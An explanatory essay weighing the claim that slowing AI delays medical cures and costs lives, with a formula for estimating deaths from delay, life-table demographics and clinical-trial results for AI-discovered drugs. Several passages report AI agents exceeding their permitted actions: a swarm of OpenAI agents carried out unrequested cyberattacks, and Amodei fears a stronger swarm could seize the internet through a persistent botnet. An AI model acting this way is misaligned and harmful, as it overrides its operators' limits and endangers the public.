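# Does slowing AI cost lives by delaying cures? How to judge the claim

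## What the argument says and who makes it

Scientists already use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins and read medical scans, and the companies building the most capable systems expect later ones to help cure cancer and other major diseases. One argument against slowing AI down rests on that expectation. The argument is that if a law or an agreement slows AI's progress, any cures AI brings will come later, and some people will die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived.

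Opponents describe the argument in nearly the same terms as its supporters. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* introduces an interview with Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The introduction grants that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, including research. Javorsky disputes the premise that it can cure cancer.

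In this debate, a slowdown means any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities improve, whether by law, by agreement or by a company's own choice. The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for slower progress, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. The argument against a slowdown was at least three years old by then.

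### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the harshest version of the claim in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Most of the manifesto is about his faith in technology and his aversion to regulation, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that he thought AI could fix, so his claim covers more than cures.

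Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who was to be a star guest at Schumer's next AI forum that same month, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported. Some of the press was scathing. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* accused him of arguing against a strawman. A commentator at Fortune (2023) wondered whether anyone was seriously asking for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. But the interviewer in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, who also wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, said in his introduction that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

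The Fortune commentator's first point is weaker than it looks. Proposals to slow AI mostly aim at general-purpose models, without singling out medicine. But if those models are the ones that would speed up medical research, slowing them would slow medicine too, whatever the sponsors intend. The second point is a stronger objection. Andreessen counted the people AI would save but left out anyone it might kill, so his total cannot settle what the policy should be.

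Calling deaths from delayed cures "murder" does not change how many there are. A legislator who votes for a slowdown intends to protect people, not kill them, and cannot know who would have received a treatment that nobody has yet invented. Defenders of the argument sometimes compare the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. That comparison works when the surgeon is ready to perform a known operation, but much less well when the operation is still a forecast and might endanger everyone else in the hospital. A reader can reject the accusation of murder and still accept that if a slowdown delays a working cure, people will die because of the delay.

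### Barnett's trade-off

Matthew Barnett makes a version of the case that critics can test in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, posted in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He argues against longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Barnett thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects that far ahead, so he bases his case on the faster medical progress, higher incomes and wider choice of products that AI could bring to people alive now.

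He accepts that some delays would be justified. In his view, a one-year delay would be worth it if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay for a single percentage point would not, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster medicine might have saved would die in that decade. Between those two cases, he says, the answer depends on people's estimates. He thinks the chance that AI causes extinction is very low, and that delay would hardly lower it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use rather than long reflection beforehand.

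Barnett also argues that people who fear extinction assume an AI of enormous ability, which should be able to do enormous good as well. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to be extremely capable of attack but little help in medical research. However, the comparison is limited because a new drug must be tested in patients for years, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease needs no one's approval.

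His argument from aeroplanes is the weaker one. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it, and people worried about extinction doubt that the world would survive an AI disaster. Barnett was also writing before the summer of 2026. He described current models as ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of their interactions with users, and saw no empirical reason to suspect that they were faking this behaviour. Some months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. One such incident does not refute a claim about the vast majority of interactions, but it makes the low estimate of risk harder to accept without more evidence.

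### Two people who want the cures and slower progress

That episode is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down, though his views are inconvenient for both camps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits of AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. His father's death strongly illustrates Andreessen's point that people can die when a cure is delayed by a few years.

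Amodei nevertheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that this progress, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. His second reason is the attack by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage and hurt no one, but he worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

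He also explains why he did not want a slowdown earlier. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of that day were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Present models do show it, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If a delay of one or two years fell in full on medicine, his 5–10 years would become 6–12. He asks for the slowdown even though, under his own forecast, such a delay would do very great medical harm.

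That forecast deserves some suspicion, partly because Amodei runs a company that sells the technology. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* also quotes a post in which he called the phrase "AI will cure cancer" more of a cliché than an inspiration and accepted the criticism that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley and a former protégée of Amodei, is one of the doubters. They met at Stanford fifteen years ago, when he worked in a laboratory that developed early cancer screens, and he advised her on how to enter the field. Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. In June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries, she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. One in four carriers of her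 mutation will have faced breast cancer by the age of 40, she writes, and her mother was diagnosed at 45. Pierson is 35, and a cure in the next few years would come at a very good time for her, but she still hopes for delays to AI.

One reason is that Pierson does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, and it has made remarkable progress in mathematics and coding, which share some of those features. Cancer data come from biological experiments and trials on patients, which cannot be rushed. Pierson also says that doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. But she is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would cheer for more powerful systems if cures were their only result. Her other reason is that the same systems will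 change much else, and institutions are not ready. According to Transformer, she ends by writing that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if that lets people approach the new world more carefully.

Pierson and Amodei reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Pierson doubts that the cure is near, so she thinks she gives up less by waiting. Amodei thinks it may be near, so he would accept a delay only for a large gain in safety. Pierson's willingness to wait applies only to her own risk. A patient with a year to live might choose differently, and a slowdown would make them both wait.

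### The reaction in September 2026

Columnists replied to Amodei's essay within days, and some of them brought up patients. A columnist at Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, wrote that a slowdown could mean "insights missed, diagnoses delayed", and tools kept from people who want them. Most of the column's examples already exist: software that flags a nodule on a lung scan or drafts a doctor's notes, and a model that spots heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI by June 2026, and all of them would stay in use if the development of new general-purpose models slowed.

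The columnist rightly complains that politicians lump all AI together, but then makes the same mistake by treating Amodei's proposal as a threat to hospital software. Two of the column's examples are relevant to whether slowing AI would delay cures. OpenAI had just described how scientists use its general-purpose models to look for antibiotics, and Anthropic was setting up biology laboratories for a drug discovery programme. The columnist also worries that alarm about the most advanced systems could scare patients and hospitals away from useful tools. This is a separate concern, because talk about AI could cause that harm even if no company slowed down.

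The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) mentions medicine in passing, as one of several fields that AI has advanced since OpenAI held back an early language model, GPT-2, in 2019. The writer is much more concerned that common standards would protect large companies from new competitors, and that foreign governments would gain a say over what Americans may build.

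Officials gave other reasons. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States under a moratorium, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims. Later that month, Trump promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to outgrow the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A person can accept or reject these arguments about rivalry, growth and motive without any view on cures.

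Company leaders do talk about cures, often to support some other request. In September 2025 Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might figure out how to cure cancer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has asked the US government to streamline how the FDA tests and approves treatments, and Amodei has asked for a fast track for promising drugs. Transformer reports all three statements. A politician could support faster drug approval and still vote to slow AI.

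### Kinds of slowdown

How much a slowdown would set back medicine depends on what is slowed. A pause stops a defined kind of AI development for a stated or open-ended period. In 2026, OpenAI voluntarily halted its biggest training run for a few weeks after its model Astra turned out to be extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes this pause and explains that such pauses tend to be short because rivals can win a company's customers and researchers while it waits.

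Pacing means development continues, but only as fast as safety work and outside checks can keep up. Amodei proposes this, and he stresses that it does not mean an end to model training. In practice, pacing and a pause can be hard to tell apart. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The pause would delay any cures that depend on advanced AI, while the ban would rule out any cure that only a superintelligence could find, unless a later government lifted the ban.

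Under all of these, companies could keep running their present models, and doctors and researchers could keep using them. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could transform medicine. The loss from a slowdown is therefore the extra help the next models would have given, minus whatever scientists can still get from the present ones.

Limits on access are different from a slowdown and can hurt research without one. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared that someone might use the model to develop biological weapons. Pierson notes that, for a time, the newer model was far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A safer model might have needed fewer blocks, so time spent on safety could also help medical research.

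### How a drug reaches patients

Developing a new drug usually begins with a target, often a protein involved in the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test the best candidates in cell cultures and animals to see whether they work and are not poisonous. If the results are good, the developer asks the regulator for permission to try the drug in people. In phase 1, doctors give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses are safe. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it helps. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The developer then sends the evidence to the regulator, who decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. Most candidates that enter human trials fail, and a successful one commonly takes ten years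 or more to go from the first laboratory work to approval.

AI could help at any of these stages, but more intelligence would speed up some more than others. A better model may propose a molecule in an afternoon, but checking whether patients are still free of cancer after five years would still take five years. Readers of an earlier forum post, *The costs of caution*, debated this point. One observed that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccine in hardly any time, and that trials, production and distribution took nearly all the remaining time. Another agreed that such bottlenecks would slow progress but still thought that AI could advance medicine by a century.

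### The questions that decide it

A simple formula shows where people can disagree. Suppose a slowdown delays the relevant AI by *D* years. Only some of that delay may reach patients, because trials, factories or hospitals may be what holds a treatment up. Call that share the pass-through, *p*, which runs from 0 (none of the delay) to 1 (all of it). If the treatments would eventually prevent *M* deaths a year, the slowdown costs roughly

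*D* × *p* × *M*

lives. With invented numbers, a two-year delay, a pass-through of one half and treatments that prevent 500,000 deaths a year give 500,000 lives lost. With a pass-through of one tenth the same slowdown costs 100,000.

Andreessen wrote as though every term were large, while Pierson thinks at least one is small. How many lives a particular proposal would lose depends on how many deaths from disease AI could prevent, and how soon. It also depends on whether the proposal would delay the models that matter for medicine or developers outside its reach would build them just as fast, and on how much of any delay would reach patients. Faster trials, or specialised scientific AI built for a single task such as predicting protein structures, might produce some of the same cures anyway, and the lives saved by those cures should be left out of the total.

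A slowdown might also prevent deaths. The largest consideration is catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills all or most people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed against delayed cures in a 2026 paper. Judging this tradeoff requires estimating how much safer the extra time would make AI, which depends on what companies and governments do with it. Barnett and Amodei agree that this matters, but they disagree about how much safer AI would become and about whose deaths to count. Barnett does not rest his case on people who may live in the far future. Someone who does count them could accept all his medical estimates and still favor delay.

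## Counting the deaths a delay would cause

In the formula *D* × *p* × *M*, *D* is the length of the slowdown, which a proposal usually states or a reader can at least guess. The pass-through, *p*, is harder to estimate. *M* is the number of deaths that AI-enabled medicine would prevent each year once the treatments are in full use. It is the easiest input to misuse, because it looks like a number one could copy from a table of world deaths.

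### Why a year's delay costs a year of full effect

A short delay now can cause many deaths even when the cures are decades away. To take invented numbers, suppose AI leads to a group of treatments that first reach patients in 2040. They prevent 100,000 deaths that year, 200,000 the next, and so on until they prevent a million a year from 2049 onwards. If all of this happens one year later, the delay causes no deaths before 2040, but 100,000 more people die in each of the ten years from 2040 to 2049. From 2050, the number of deaths each year is the same with or without the delay. The extra deaths total a million, which is the number the treatments prevent each year once they are in full use.

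The same holds for any gradual rise. Let *a*(*t*) be the number of deaths that the treatments prevent in year *t*, and suppose it eventually settles at *M*. The slowdown shifts this curve *D* × *p* years to the right, giving *a*(*t* − *Dp*). Adding up the gap between the two curves over all years gives *D* × *p* × *M*. A slower rise spreads the deaths caused by the delay over more years without changing their total.

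The estimated number of deaths is smaller if the same cure would also come from another source. If AI would have produced a treatment in 2040 and ordinary research would have found it in 2041, a three-year delay in AI makes patients wait only one extra year. The further off a cure is, the more time there is for another source to emerge, and this is a better reason to give distant cures less weight than the fact that they are distant.

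### From 62 million deaths to two million

United Nations figures reproduced in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) put the world's deaths in 2024 at 62.4 million, or about 170,000 a day. At that rate, a one-year slowdown in AI could cause at most 62.4 million deaths. It would cause that many only if AI could otherwise have prevented every death, including those from murders and car crashes, and if the slowdown delayed treatments for patients by a full year.

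If AI-enabled medicine would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, *M* is about 6.2 million a year. With a pass-through of 0.3, a one-year slowdown then costs about 1.9 million lives. Neither input is an estimate of what AI will do, and other choices give very different totals:

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Pass-through 0.1 | Pass-through 0.3 | Pass-through 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
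| 1% | 62,000 | 190,000 | 620,000 |
| 10% | 620,000 | 1.9 million | 6.2 million |
| 50% | 3.1 million | 9.3 million | 31 million |

The largest figure is 500 times the smallest, so a total is of little use without its inputs. Even 62,000 deaths would be a great loss, though, and people who propose a slowdown should have to explain what they expect it to achieve.

The ceiling will also rise as the world's population ages. The projections give 63.6 million deaths in 2026 and 91.9 million in 2050. A delay would cause deaths in the years when the treatments would have taken effect, so someone who expects the cures around 2050 should take *M* as a share of 92 million. If *M* is a tenth of that and the pass-through is still 0.3, each year of slowdown would cause about 2.8 million deaths.

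### Barnett's billion

Barnett estimated that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths among people whom faster medicine might have saved. At the 2024 rate, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. The yearly projections in Statistics Times add up to about 685 million deaths for 2026 to 2035. The projected ten-year total first passes 900 million in the period from 2044 to 2053, and a billion in the period from 2054 to 2063.

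His figure is therefore too high for the next ten years, even if AI could have prevented every death in them. It is more plausible for the middle of the century. If AI would otherwise have had its full effect on medicine by about 2050, a ten-year delay would cause the deaths of the following decade, which come to nearly a billion. But this assumes that the pass-through is 1 and that AI would prevent almost all deaths. Some of the dead would also be people not yet born, while Barnett bases his argument on people alive now.

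With the more modest inputs of a tenth and 0.3, a ten-year delay would cause about 21 million deaths at the death rates projected for 2026 to 2035. That number is still large enough to make Barnett's argument serious, but a reader who starts from the figure of a billion may be overstating the loss by a factor of nearly fifty.

### Deaths and years of life

Counting deaths treats a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old alike. The alternative is to count life-years, the years people would have gone on to live. The two counts can give quite different impressions of the same cure, because a person who survives one disease will later die of something else.

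In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz examined the effect of curing cancer, which then caused nearly 18 percent of deaths in the United States. He explained that an immediate cure would have prevented 350,000 deaths in the following year. Hardly any of the survivors would have died of something else so soon. Out of 30,000 people saved in one month, he estimated that about 24 would die of another cause before the month was over. But as the survivors grew older, more of them would die of heart disease and other illnesses. In the long run, he found, the end of cancer would add only about 2.3 years, or 3 percent, to the life expectancy of American men at the death rates of 1964.

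The reason is that the remaining causes of death crowd together in old age. Keyfitz measured this with a number called *H*. If *l*(*a*) is the share of people still alive at age *a*, then

*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*.

When death rates at every age fall by some small percentage, life expectancy rises by *H* times that percentage. *H* would be 1 if people of all ages had the same risk of dying, and 0 if everyone died at the same age. For American men, it was about 0.33 in 1930, when infections still killed many of the young, and about 0.21 in 1964, so the same percentage cut in death rates would have added less to life expectancy in 1964. Keyfitz treated causes of death as independent. If people who survive cancer are frailer than others their age, as he thought likely, even the small gains he estimated are too large.

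Later figures show the same pattern. In the official *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, a newborn had a 31 percent chance of eventually dying of heart disease, but eliminating heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy. Cancer caused 9.7 million deaths worldwide in 2022, half of them among people aged 30 to 69. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* that preventing every cancer death in that age range would raise the world's life expectancy by 1.16 years.

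Such figures make a cure for cancer look less important than it is, because they are averages over everyone, including the majority who would never have died of the disease. In the American heart disease figures, the average gain is almost four years, but all of it goes to 31 percent of people, who gain nearly 13 years each. A recent estimate for cancer is similar. *Eliminating cancer deaths generate 186 trillion total economic benefits* (2026), a note from the technology think tank ITIF, draws on a working paper by the economists Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson. They estimated that ending American cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths over the next 35 years and add 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death averted.

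On that basis, the 1.9 million deaths in the earlier example would mean losing roughly 23 million life-years. The conversion suits diseases of old age in rich countries, but it would be far too low for a disease that kills the young, because each death loses many more years of life. In one district of rural South Africa, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis killed so many young adults in 2004–2007 that ending both would have added 10 years to the life expectancy of a 15-year-old boy and 14.7 years to that of a 15-year-old girl, according to *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa*.

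For most other diseases, the years of life gained per death prevented will probably fall. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or older, compared with 17 percent in 1995. A cure that arrives then will prevent more deaths than it would today, but many of the people it saves will have fewer years left to live.

### Curing single diseases and slowing ageing

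Eliminating several diseases together adds much more to life expectancy than the sum of the gains from eliminating each one alone. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used Chinese death records for 2019 to recalculate life expectancy with four causes of death removed one at a time. Life expectancy rose by 8.13 years without cardiovascular disease, 2.68 without cancer, 0.88 without respiratory disease and 0.24 without diabetes, which add up to about 12 years. Removing all four together raised it by 28.26 years, because a person saved from cancer would not then die of heart disease a few years later.

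The exact figure deserves little trust, because it implies an average life of nearly 108 years and the researchers did not correct for unreported deaths. But the gap between 12 and 28 shows why the kind of medicine a slowdown would delay matters so much. Keyfitz had already argued in 1977 that if cancer and heart disease are only different signs of ageing in the body's cells, then curing one of them may make little difference, and the proper target is ageing itself.

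Nick Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) assume that superintelligence would hit that target. They use the mortality hazard, the probability that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it. For healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, the hazard is about 0.07 percent. If medicine could keep everyone at that level permanently, he calculates, the average remaining life would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. He puts the present average at 40 years, and raises it only to 60 in a case where medicine improves but does not affect ageing.

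Under Bostrom's assumptions, a cure for ageing would cut the world's death rate from its present level of about 7.6 per thousand people a year to about 0.7. Roughly nine in ten deaths would stop, so *M* would be about 57 million a year, compared with 9.7 million for cancer. With a pass-through of 1 in both cases, delaying the ageing cure by a year would cause about six times as many deaths as delaying a cancer cure by a year.

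The gap is far wider when counted in life-years. Figures from Sun, Liang and colleagues imply that people lost about 250 million years of life to cancer in 2022, measured against Japan's high life expectancy. If 57 million people each lost 1,400 years, they would lose about 80 billion years in total, more than 300 times as much.

Two people can therefore agree about cancer, heart disease and the pass-through, yet reach totals hundreds of times apart because only one of them thinks AI will stop ageing. Even a small chance of this dominates the total. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 800 million life-years, about three times the figure for cancer. Supporters of the argument can fairly say that a chance of this size is worth taking seriously, but critics can reply that nobody knows whether the right chance is one in ten or one in a million, so the total mostly reflects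 the forecaster's optimism. It seems best to give separate totals for known diseases and for ageing, so that a possible cure for ageing doesn't inflate the estimate for known diseases.

### Common errors

The most obvious mistake is to count all deaths as preventable. A subtler one is to count every death from diseases that AI might cure, as though medicine would not otherwise improve. A slowdown of AI does not cause a death that ordinary progress will prevent anyway. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* forecasts that global life expectancy will rise by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050 in its main scenario, and by a further 5.3 years in a more optimistic one.

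A new treatment is unlikely to reach the whole world at once, though people also tend to assume it will. Health care is uneven even within the European Union. *The contribution of avoidable mortality to life expectancy differences and lifespan disparities* estimates by simulation that men in the newer member states would live about 4 years longer, and women 1.7 years, if those states had the same rates of avoidable death as the older ones. Some of that gap comes from injuries, so better access to medicine would not close all of it.

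If a treatment takes twenty years to spread and a delay in its invention pushes the whole rollout back equally, the delay causes as many deaths as it would if everyone got the treatment immediately, but those deaths come later. The number is lower if some patients would never get the treatment, since they should not be counted in *M*. It is also lower if poor countries are waiting for clinics and trained staff that would take just as long without the slowdown, because the slowdown then delays their patients' treatment by less.

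The last error is to count the whole value of a cure as the loss from a temporary slowdown. Moore and Philipson's figure of 30.7 million is the number of deaths the United States would avoid over 35 years if cancer deaths ended. A one-year delay would cause about a thirty-fifth of that, or 900,000 deaths, even with a pass-through of 1. Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, and he builds a separate model for launching it later. The full loss is the right figure only if the cure never comes, as might happen under the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose.

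## Judging how much AI would add to medicine

If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would cause fifty times as many deaths as it would if AI prevented one death in a hundred. People who expect the larger share mostly reason from what a far more capable AI could do in a laboratory. Those who call the benefits speculative point to AI's clinical results so far, which are some promising trials and very few finished treatments. The two groups are therefore often talking about different systems, one about future AI and the other about today's.

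### The compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case that AI's share of medical progress would be large. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct experiments through people or robots. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

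He reasons from the history of biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress. Most of these are ways to measure living things or change them precisely, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that the rest of medicine mostly follows from them.

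He bases this on several observations. A tiny number of scientists make most of the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often had little funding. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

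Amodei stops at a factor of ten because he accepts that more than a lack of intelligence holds biology back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Biological data are noisy, and the body's chemistry is so complex that the effect of any one part is hard to isolate. Laws and habits also slow progress. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, though he expects it to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs to need about a year.

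The weakest step in this argument is the one from discoveries to treatments. Suppose an advance takes ten years of laboratory work before any trial begins, five to make the discovery and five to turn it into something doctors could test. If AI makes only the discovery ten times faster, the ten years become five and a half, less than a twofold gain. To get a tenfold gain, AI has to speed up nearly all of the work. Amodei recognises this, so he insists on treating AI as a "virtual biologist" who runs the whole research process, not as a tool for analysing data. But a virtual biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, calls his vision inspiring but argues that biology first needs faster experiments and better data.

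The CRISPR example is also less persuasive than it looks. In hindsight the discovery seems to have been available for 25 years, but scientists in the 1980s could not have known which of the many oddities in bacterial DNA would matter. An AI could examine far more of them, but it would still need experiments to find out which were useful.

The essay's section on health ends with a list of what the compressed century might bring, including reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a drop of at least 95 percent in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of 150 years. Amodei says he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

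Some of the items go beyond his own premise. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades and infers that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would be 36 percent of its present level after 50 years and 13 percent after 100. A 95 percent fall would take nearly 150 years, so even compressing a full century of progress would not achieve it unless the decline sped up.

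The prediction that lifespans could double is less well supported. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that slowing ageing would need different methods. Keyfitz's calculations imply that curing one disease at a time could not continue that trend. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50 percent, so the idea is worth taking seriously, but nobody has shown the same effect in people.

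### AI-discovered drugs in trials

The usual figures for how AI-discovered drugs perform come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis of companies that built their research around AI. Seventy-five AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015. In phase 1, 80–90 percent succeeded, well above the industry's historical average. In phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the same as the historical average.

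Phase 1 mainly tests safety and phase 2 looks for a benefit, so the results suggest that AI is good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties but has not yet made researchers better at choosing what a drug should act on. Choosing the right target matters more for saving lives, because a safe drug that acts on the wrong protein won't cure the disease.

However, the phase 2 figure is based on few molecules. If four out of ten drugs succeed, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The data are consistent with either a large improvement or a decline.

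AI contributed more to rentosertib than to any other drug that has got as far in development. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs and eventually kills. More than three million people have IPF, and the standard drugs only slow it down. The developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to find a target protein, TNIK, and another to design a molecule that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts the usual time at three to five years.

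*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a phase 2a trial, a small early trial in patients. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to take either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which. Eighteen patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took the placebo.

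The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, the developers report in *AI Meets IPF*. The smallest change that makes a real difference to patients is about 80 millilitres, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo.

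This is encouraging, but the groups were small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. By a rough calculation from those ranges, the difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres, with an interval from slightly below zero to around 240. The drug may work very well, or chance may have produced most of the difference. The measurements are also noisy. In two patients, readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Twelve weeks is also too short to learn whether patients live longer.

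Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, phase 3 trial. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the company aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 sites in China and treat them for a year, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, but the drug could still fail. Ziritaxestat, another drug for IPF, did not slow the loss of lung capacity in either of its two phase 3 trials.

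Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further ahead. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reported that in two phase 3 trials, 61 and 52 percent of patients on the drug saw their skin disease improve by at least 90 percent, compared with 5 and 4 percent on placebo. In a direct comparison with an existing pill, Sotyktu, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. The FDA is due to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

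It is hard to know how much of this success to credit to AI. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI" without explaining what the AI did. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, which has been on sale since 2022, so the choice of target was not new. Insilico calls its phase 3 trial the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI, even though zasocitinib had already finished several phase 3 trials. Any count of AI's successes depends on how much AI a drug needs to qualify.

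The same goes for failures. The AI vendor IntuitionLabs includes SGR-2921 in its survey of AI-discovered drugs. Schrödinger, the drug's developer, stopped work on it in August 2025 after two patients died because of the treatment. A critic who counts SGR-2921 against AI should also count zasocitinib in AI's favour.

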